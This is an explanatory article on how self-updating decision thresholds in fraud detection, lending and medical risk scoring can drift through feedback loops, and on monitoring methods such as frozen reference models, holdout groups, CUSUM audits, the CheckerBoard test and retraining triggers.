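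Each user in the first group has the resource 97% of the time while the signal is high and 2% of the time while it is low. Fioravanti and colleagues simulated the system 2,000 times and found that a user's average share depended entirely on the controller's starting state. In every simulation, the system would have appeared to work as intended to someone who monitored only the total.

Similarly, a lender might meet its target default rate whether it lends mostly to graduates or mostly to freelancers, and its earliest records could determine which group gets the loans.

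The theorem is more general than the example. It applies when users choose from a finite set of actions and the controller has integral action, under some technical conditions that ordinary digital systems usually meet. The conformal rule shows why the starting value can have a lasting effect. With a target of 10% and an h of 0.05, every update is a multiple of 0.005, so a threshold that starts at 0.500 can never have the same value as one that starts at 0.502. Two thresholds that are 0.002 apart would treat almost everyone alike, so the theorem shows only that independence from the starting value isn't guaranteed. The starting value can matter much more, as it does in the example with ten users.

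One remedy is to let the controller slowly forget. A leaky version of the integral rule pulls the threshold back towards a fixed reference value r in each round:

q(t+1) = r + 0.99 × (q(t) − r) + h × (error(t) − target).

In the simulations by Fioravanti and colleagues, a controller of this kind gave each user the same long-run share from either starting state, but the total no longer matched its target. This is because, in the formula, the threshold can settle above r only if a steady excess of errors balances the pull towards r. If it settles 0.2 above r and h is 0.05, the error rate is 4 percentage points above the target. An operator who uses a leaky rule gets more predictable treatment of individuals but a less accurate total.

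*On Classical Control and Smart Cities* (Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues, 2018) proves that a linear system of this type has a single long-run pattern if all its parts forget their past and every possible user response keeps at least some minimum probability. If a response can have a probability of zero, the system may again depend on where it started, even if all its parts forget their past. Random audits meet a similar minimum-probability condition by giving every applicant some chance of a loan.

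*Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) proposes ergodicity as part of a legal standard. It defines equal treatment as giving everyone the same information and the same result in a single round, and equal impact as giving everyone the same long-run average result, whatever the starting conditions. A lender that offers everyone $50,000 treats them equally, but people on low incomes may default more often and then lose access to credit. If the lender instead offers everyone three times their salary, the loans differ, but more people may be able to repay and build a credit history.

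Zhou and colleagues simulated mortgage lending to 1,000 American households from 2002 to 2020, using census data on income and race. The lender approved everyone for the first two years, then retrained its scoring model annually and kept the same cut-off. Over five runs, the average default rates of Black, white and Asian households fell towards a similar level. This is encouraging, but every run began with universal approval, so the simulation doesn't show whether the result depends on the lender's initial decisions. Testing that would require some runs in which the lender began by refusing most of one group.

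## How to detect the drift early

Every update rule depends on assumptions that an operator can't fully check in advance, so the operator also needs to notice when a threshold starts to drift. The usual monitors are poor at detecting this because they track accuracy, changes in the incoming data, or differences between consecutive periods, and a feedback loop can distort all three.

### Why ordinary monitors miss it

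Operators normally calculate accuracy from recorded outcomes, which the system's own decisions have already affected. For example, as the fraud detector keeps resetting its threshold to the 99th percentile of the transactions it passed, the threshold tightens and a smaller share of the passed transactions turns out to be fraudulent. A report based on that share would show steady improvement while the detector flagged more and more honest customers.

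*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem with a hospital model that predicts unplanned readmissions within 30 days. Follow-up appointments for high-risk patients prevent some of the readmissions the model predicts, so fewer of its warnings come true even though the model is as good as before. In simulations, a monitor that ignored this effect gave the fastest alarm when risk changed for every patient, partly because recorded accuracy had already dropped when the hospital started using the model. In some other cases, it was among the slowest.

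Outcomes can take months to arrive, so many operators watch the features of incoming cases instead. *MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) points out that a change in features is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accuracy. The link between features and outcomes can change while the features stay the same, and a model may stay accurate on unfamiliar cases. A common shortcut is to have experts label cases only after a feature detector raises an alarm. The paper proves that this has no useful worst-case guarantee, whatever the detector, because nobody checks the model if the detector stays silent.

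A correct alarm still doesn't identify the cause. In a medical example from Barboza and colleagues, a change in the severity of patients' illness can alter the recorded link between a treatment and recovery, even though the treatment works as well as ever. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) adds faults in the data pipeline as another possible cause. A jump in applicants with no income, for example, could come from a recession or a broken import. The paper's method reproduces the observed change on older cases with known outcomes to estimate how much damage each source does. But separating data faults from changes in the population doesn't show whether the model caused the population to change.

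Many monitors also compare each period with the one before, so the baseline moves with the system. Suppose the fraud detector handles 10,000 transactions per round and flags 1% of them in round 1 and 1.99% in round 2. Chance typically moves a fixed baseline of 100 flags per round by about 10, so a count of 199 is clearly more than chance variation. From round 50 to round 51, the share flagged rises from 39.5% to 40.1%. This 0.6-point rise is smaller than the standard error of a comparison between two rounds (0.7 points), so a monitor that compares consecutive rounds would usually miss it. Comparing round 51 with round 41 would show a rise of 6.3 points, about nine standard errors.

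The detector's own calibration data is the worst baseline. Each new threshold is set to flag 1% of the transactions passed in the previous round, so checking the threshold against those transactions would always show that the target was met.

### What to keep outside the loop

To detect the drift, the operator needs to compare the live system with something the loop can't change. The easiest safeguard is a log of every threshold, with its date, the model version and the source of the data used to set it. For the fraud detector, the entry for round 2 would show that the calibration data excluded every flagged transaction, revealing the flaw before the threshold had moved far. Without such records, a loop is hard to trace afterwards, as with the American police force that kept no record of where its cars went.

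The operator can also keep a frozen copy of the original model and threshold that scores every new case but makes no decisions. In round 51, the frozen model would still flag 1% of transactions, while the live one flagged 40.1%. Both score the same transactions, so the updates must have caused the difference. If the frozen model's flag rate had also risen, that would mean the incoming transactions had changed, though the frozen model alone wouldn't be enough to explain why.

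Finding those reasons requires a group of cases that the system does not influence. The table applies when the live model is flagging more cases than it used to.

| Frozen model's flags among people the system affects | Frozen model's flags in the outside group | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | The updates |
| Rising | Steady | People's responses to the system |
| Rising | Rising | External drift or a data fault |

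Several causes can operate at once. The table covers only changes in the scores. If the same kinds of people start to have different outcomes, the operator needs outcome data from both groups to detect the change.

#### The cost of an outside group

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a holdout group for medical risk scores. Its example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Doctors would treat a random group of patients without calculating the score, and researchers would fit the next version of the score to that group alone. Patients who received a score but no extra treatment can't serve as the holdout group, because a reassuring score may be the reason they went untreated.

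The patients in the group lose the benefit of the score, so its size matters. Write N for the number of patients, n for the number in the group, k₁ for the average cost of care without a score, and k₂(n) for the average cost with a score fitted to n patients. The total cost is

n × k₁ + (N − n) × k₂(n).

Suppose N is 100,000, k₁ is 10 and k₂(n) is 8 + 500/n. The total is lowest, at 819,500, with a group of 5,000. It rises to 851,500 with a group of 1,000, because the score is less accurate, and to 842,000 with a group of 20,000, because too many people go without a score. With this learning curve, a population four times as large needs a group only twice as large.

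Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that if the hospital keeps an outside group of patients who are treated without the score, the harm from imperfect scores can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), where N is the population size. The harm grows at least in proportion to N if the hospital either never updates its score or retrains it on patients whose treatment the score has influenced. They argue that refusing to have an outside group can be the less ethical choice, because everyone then gets a worse score. They acknowledge that this argument is weaker where going without a score could be fatal. Doctors might also learn to predict the score and apply their predictions to the outside group, which the hospital could prevent by giving that group separate doctors.

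A group used only for monitoring can be smaller than one used to fit a model. With 1,000 transactions per round, a rise in the flagging rate from 1% to 2% is already about three standard errors.

#### Audits and running totals

These comparisons can show that a threshold has moved and suggest why, but only outcomes can show whether the move was a mistake. Random audits, which can correct a threshold's calibration data, also supply outcomes for monitoring. Ginart and colleagues prove that labelling batches of cases on a fixed schedule is close to optimal in the worst case. When accuracy is drifting, old labels go out of date, so halving the error in the estimated accuracy takes about eight times as many labels, compared with four times when accuracy is stable.

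Small audits are noisy, so it helps to accumulate evidence over several rounds. The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Suppose an operator audits 100 cases per round and normally finds two errors. It keeps a running total S:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + errors(t) − 3).

Suppose a team checks 100 decisions each round, and the normal error rate is 2%. A running total, S, increases by the number of errors found in each round minus 3, but never falls below zero. The 3 is the expected number of errors plus an allowance of one, so S usually stays near zero. An alarm sounds when S reaches 8. If the error rate doubles to 4%, S grows by about one per round, and the alarm sounds after about eight rounds. An alarm that required eight errors in a single round would take about 20 rounds on average. While the error rate stays at 2%, either rule gives a false alarm less than once in 900 rounds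 on average.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) adapts CUSUM to medical models whose warnings change treatment. The adapted version uses only patients who received standard care, and tests whether patients with the same predicted risk still have bad outcomes at the same rate. On hospital records, it raised an alarm during the Covid-19 pandemic for a fixed model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery.

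Simulations show that retraining can interfere with the monitor. After a large change in risk, retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 observations. After a small change, fewer than half of the runs produced an alarm, because retraining had often repaired the model first. This repair helps when the drift is external, but in a feedback loop the alarm could fail to sound because the model had learned to fit its own effects. The false alarm guarantee also holds only if the operator keeps the monitoring data separate from the data used for updates.

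A strictly applied threshold makes detection harder. When doctors in the simulations treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, the test was much slower to detect a change among high-risk patients, since few of them remained in its data. Random assignment helps by adding outcomes that are otherwise rare. In the 2023 study by Feng and colleagues, it sped up detection of changes in how patients fared under the less common treatment, but slowed detection for the more common one. An operator with few audits should therefore concentrate them on the kinds of cases whose outcomes the system rarely records.

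### The CheckerBoard test

An operator can also test for self-induced drift by experiment. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, which temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern and checks whether the incoming data follow it.

1. Divide the range of one feature into bands. Predict "yes" for every case in alternate bands and "no" for every case in the others, whatever the model would have predicted.
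2. After 1,000 cases, swap the two predictions. Keep swapping every 1,000 cases.
3. For each of these trials, compare the last 100 cases with the first 100, and calculate how much more or less common each class has become.
4. Put the changes that followed correct predictions in one group and those that followed wrong predictions in another.
5. After 100,000 cases, use a statistical test to check whether the two groups differ.

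A recession should affect both groups about equally, because its timing doesn't depend on when the operator swaps the predictions. But if people who get a "yes" tend to come back, cases will become more common in the group where the prediction is "yes", and the increase will move to the other group when the predictions are swapped.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which predictions made similar cases more common. The method could detect weaker feedback in longer trials, because the loop had more time to develop. When there was no feedback, the method still reported it in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment. They consider this low, but at the 1% significance level they set, false positives should occur in no more than about 1% of runs. An operator who gets a positive result should repeat the experiment before acting on it.

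Sudden external changes caused the CheckerBoard method little trouble unless they came more often than the swaps. In the simulations, it also coped with gradual changes, though a cluster of cases that moved from one band to the next within a trial could produce a wrong result. The researchers compared it with two standard drift detectors: DDM, which tracks a model's error rate, and ADWIN, which detects changes in the data. DDM never detected the feedback, because the loop made the model's predictions more accurate. ADWIN did better than the CheckerBoard method when the deployed model used a threshold, but it can't distinguish self-induced from external drift.

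No real dataset with known self-induced drift was available, so detection was tested on three real datasets with simulated feedback added. It was nearly perfect for loan applications and water samples, except with the weakest feedback. It failed at every feedback strength for credit card transactions, of which only 0.172% were fraudulent. At that rate, a window of 100 transactions usually contains no fraud, so there is nothing to compare. This rules out the default version of the method for most fraud detectors.

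An operator should run the test early in a deployment, because once the data have stopped changing, there is no drift left to detect, even if the loop caused their current state. When the researchers gave just 25% of cases to a model with a threshold, detection fell noticeably because that model soon drove the data to a stable state. The test also requires the operator to make deliberately wrong decisions. A bank would be approving and refusing people according to their income band, which would be hard to justify to applicants or regulators.

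### Estimating the gain with small random changes

Smaller experiments can measure how strong the loop is. An estimate based only on past models can be wrong when something else changes too. In Hardt's video example, a rise in outside demand made a gain of 0.6 look like 0.8. Random changes in an experiment avoid this problem because they are unrelated to outside events.

Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, developed the method for a search engine. They add a small random number ν to each prediction before the system uses it, then check whether the next prediction for the same item moves with ν. If the feedback is linear, the estimated gain is

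covariance of ν and the next prediction / variance of ν,

with a standard error of approximately

natural spread of the next prediction / (spread of ν × √n)

for n predictions. With a natural standard deviation of 0.5, an added one of 0.1 and 100,000 predictions, the standard error is 0.016. The precision improves if the operator first subtracts the part of the next prediction that the current one already explains.

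The pilot tested a version of the method for non-linear feedback on historical records from the search engine, with simulated feedback added. Engineers were about to connect the model to other predictive systems and feared that this would create harmful loops. The method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, including a jump at the model's decision point, even though the simulated feedback broke one of the method's assumptions. This is good evidence that the statistics work, but the pilot did not find a naturally occurring loop.

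A threshold is harder to test than a search engine because it provides one observation per round instead of thousands. Suppose a lender's recalibrated thresholds vary by 0.005 for unrelated reasons, and the lender adds random changes of the same size to its threshold. The standard error of the gain is then 1/√n after n rounds, so it takes 100 rounds to estimate the gain to within about 0.1. If the lender had 100 branches, each with its own threshold and recalibration data, one round would be enough. This doesn't work if the branches share their data, because each branch's random change would then affect the other branches' thresholds.

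The random changes also cost money. Near the threshold with the lowest cost, the extra cost rises with the square of the change. Doubling the changes therefore quadruples the cost per round, but an equally precise estimate needs only a quarter as many rounds, so its total cost is about the same. Larger changes give an answer sooner, but the estimate covers the response over a wider range, and more people are treated differently. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a change of 0.005 alters the decision for 0.5% of applicants.

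Search engines face the same trade-off. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) explains that adding more noise makes the feedback easier to measure but degrades the predictions in use. The noise can add as much error as the feedback itself. In the linear model of Wager and colleagues, ignoring feedback with a gain of 0.05 adds 0.01 to the average squared error if the average squared prediction is 4. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds the same amount.

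The engineers inject the noise secretly. This suits a search engine, but a lender that made secret changes would measure only the effects of its decisions, such as which repayments it observes, and would miss how applicants respond to a published cut-off. The true gain could therefore be higher or lower than the estimate.

### Early-warning signals

A threshold's ordinary fluctuations also contain information about the gain, and observing them takes no extra work. If random noise with variance s² disturbs the threshold in every round, a loop with a higher gain takes longer to recover each time, so successive thresholds become more alike and their fluctuations grow. Near equilibrium, the lag-one autocorrelation (the correlation between the thresholds in one round and the next) equals the gain k, and the threshold's variance levels off at s² / (1 − k²), as before.

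| Gain and lag-one autocorrelation | Variance of the threshold | Rounds to halve a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 × s² | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 × s² | 7 |
| 0.99 | 50 × s² | 69 |

An operator who sees the threshold's autocorrelation and variance rising together has reason to suspect that the loop is nearing instability. If the gain approaches −1, the variance also rises, but the autocorrelation becomes strongly negative as the threshold swings back and forth.

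These signals need long records. After 40 rounds, which is ten years of quarterly recalibration, an estimated autocorrelation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.14. A detector that recalibrates every hour collects 40 rounds in less than two days. The signals can also have harmless causes. A slow economic trend raises the autocorrelation without changing the gain, and noisier data raise the variance. Damping can also raise the autocorrelation, but this cause would be identifiable from the log of updates.

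Early-warning signals fail for a loop that was unstable from the start. With a gain of 1.1, the threshold never fluctuates around an equilibrium, so there is no healthy period to compare it with. The fraud detector also gives no warning, because its gain, measured by the share of transactions it passes, stays at 0.99 in every round as it moves toward flagging everything.

Autocorrelation and variance also fail to reveal a loop that settles at the wrong threshold, because a constant bias moves the equilibrium without changing either measure. In the two-type lending example from Valdrighi and colleagues, the lender that refused 90% of its applicants had a threshold that didn't move at all.

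A system can also collapse without gradually approaching instability. *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* (van Rooyen, 2026) derives a sudden collapse in AI pipelines that reuse their own unchecked output, which happens before the model's main warning measure has grown without limit. The system then recovers only after the load falls below the level that triggered the collapse. An experiment on a working computer pipeline showed the same behaviour, but its designer had built in the feedback, so the result doesn't show how common such collapses are.

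### A test of retraining triggers

Many automatic systems retrain when a monitor raises an alarm. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) compared retraining with several alternatives. In the study, a language model chose among five possible meanings of a user's request. The system accepted choices above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a person. At least 95% of the accepted choices were supposed to be correct.

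Each test stream contained 9,000 requests, with a change somewhere between the 3,000th and the 5,000th. In one version, new topics appeared, which reduced the accuracy of accepted choices by 6.0 points if nobody updated the system. In another, two pairs of labels swapped meanings, which reduced it by 9.5 points. A switch from Portuguese to English was almost harmless. The retraining triggers used only a random audit of 5% of accepted cases. The table shows how often accuracy was below 95% in blocks of 500 requests after the change.

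| Response | New topics | Swapped labels | Change of language | Retraining runs per stream with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 94% | 96% | 3% | 0 |
| Retrain every 3,000 requests | 83% | 62% | 26% | 3.0 |
| Retrain on a DDM alarm | 91% | 65% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Retrain on an ADWIN alarm | 88% | 96% | 3% | 0 |
| Retrain when audits show a probable breach | 86% | 93% | 0% | 0 |
| Recalibrate confidence levels only | 57% | 38% | 0% | 0 |
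| Choose the threshold again every 500 requests | 37% | 21% | 0% | 0 |

The last method used a strict statistical test, Learn then Test, to choose each new threshold. It met the guarantee more often than any method that retrained, but it sent far more cases to people. With new topics, it needed 302 human labels per 1,000 requests, compared with 110 for the trigger based on a probable breach. A faster version of recalibration, added in a later analysis, reduced failures to 26% with new topics and 22% with swapped labels. The adaptive rule of Gibbs and Candès was hardly better than never updating.

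The probable-breach trigger was slow because it relied on few labels and required a 99% probability that the system had breached its guarantee. A 5% audit supplies about 25 labels per 500 accepted cases. With 25 labels, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of 4.4 points, so a fall of 6 points is hard to distinguish from chance. The first retraining typically came 1,924 requests after new topics appeared, and 2,792 after labels swapped.

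Retraining then caused a second problem. The system set its new threshold using recently labeled cases, too many of which were difficult ones it had sent to people. Brom and Weigang fixed this by using cases held out of retraining, or by weighting each case by its chance of having a label.

Most of these comparisons are exploratory. Brom and Weigang planned to show that their probable-breach trigger beat the best competitor from earlier trials, but it didn't. The method that performed best here had come last in those trials, which used shorter streams. The test covers only external drift, since the system's decisions never changed later requests. It shows that automatic retraining can be slow and unreliable even without a feedback loop. When even the best method failed in 37% of blocks, they concluded that such a change "calls for a human decision on the model".

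### Which alarm should stop automatic updates

Updates should stop when there is evidence that they have made decisions worse. The most direct way to get that evidence is to audit the cases where the live and frozen systems disagree. An alarm about the incoming data isn't enough reason by itself to stop updates, because external drift can make an update necessary.

By round 10, the fraud detector flags 9.6% of transactions and its frozen copy flags 1%, so out of 10,000 transactions, the live detector flags about 860 that the copy does not. If missing a fraudulent transaction is five times as harmful as blocking an honest one, flagging these 860 is worthwhile only if more than one in six is fraudulent. The operator checks a random 100 of them. If two are fraudulent, the live threshold is far too strict and automatic updates should stop. If 30 are, fraud has probably become more common and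 the change in threshold was justified.

The outcomes of audit loans may take years to arrive. Rather than wait, a lender could pause updates when the disagreement exceeds a set limit, for example 5% of applicants, until someone has examined the log. This will sometimes stop a justified change, but a pause is easier to reverse than years of unnecessary refusals. A reliable estimate of a gain above 1 is also a good reason to pause, since damping can't stabilise such a loop. In either case, the lender should return to the last threshold that an audit supported, because pausing at the current one would preserve the error.

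Retraining a model in response to an alarm can make a feedback loop worse. The loop has usually distorted the newest data most, and a model trained mainly on those data learns little from the older, cleaner records. If the operator also resets the monitor's baseline, the monitor no longer shows the drift that has already happened. A fraud team that accepted the 9.6% flagging rate in round 10 as normal would not get another alarm until the rate rose much further.

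Each alarm also adds another round to the loop. With a gain of 1.1 per round, quarterly recalibration multiplies an error by about 1.5 in a year. If alarms make the operator recalibrate monthly and the gain per round stays the same, the error grows by a factor of 3.1 and sets off more alarms.
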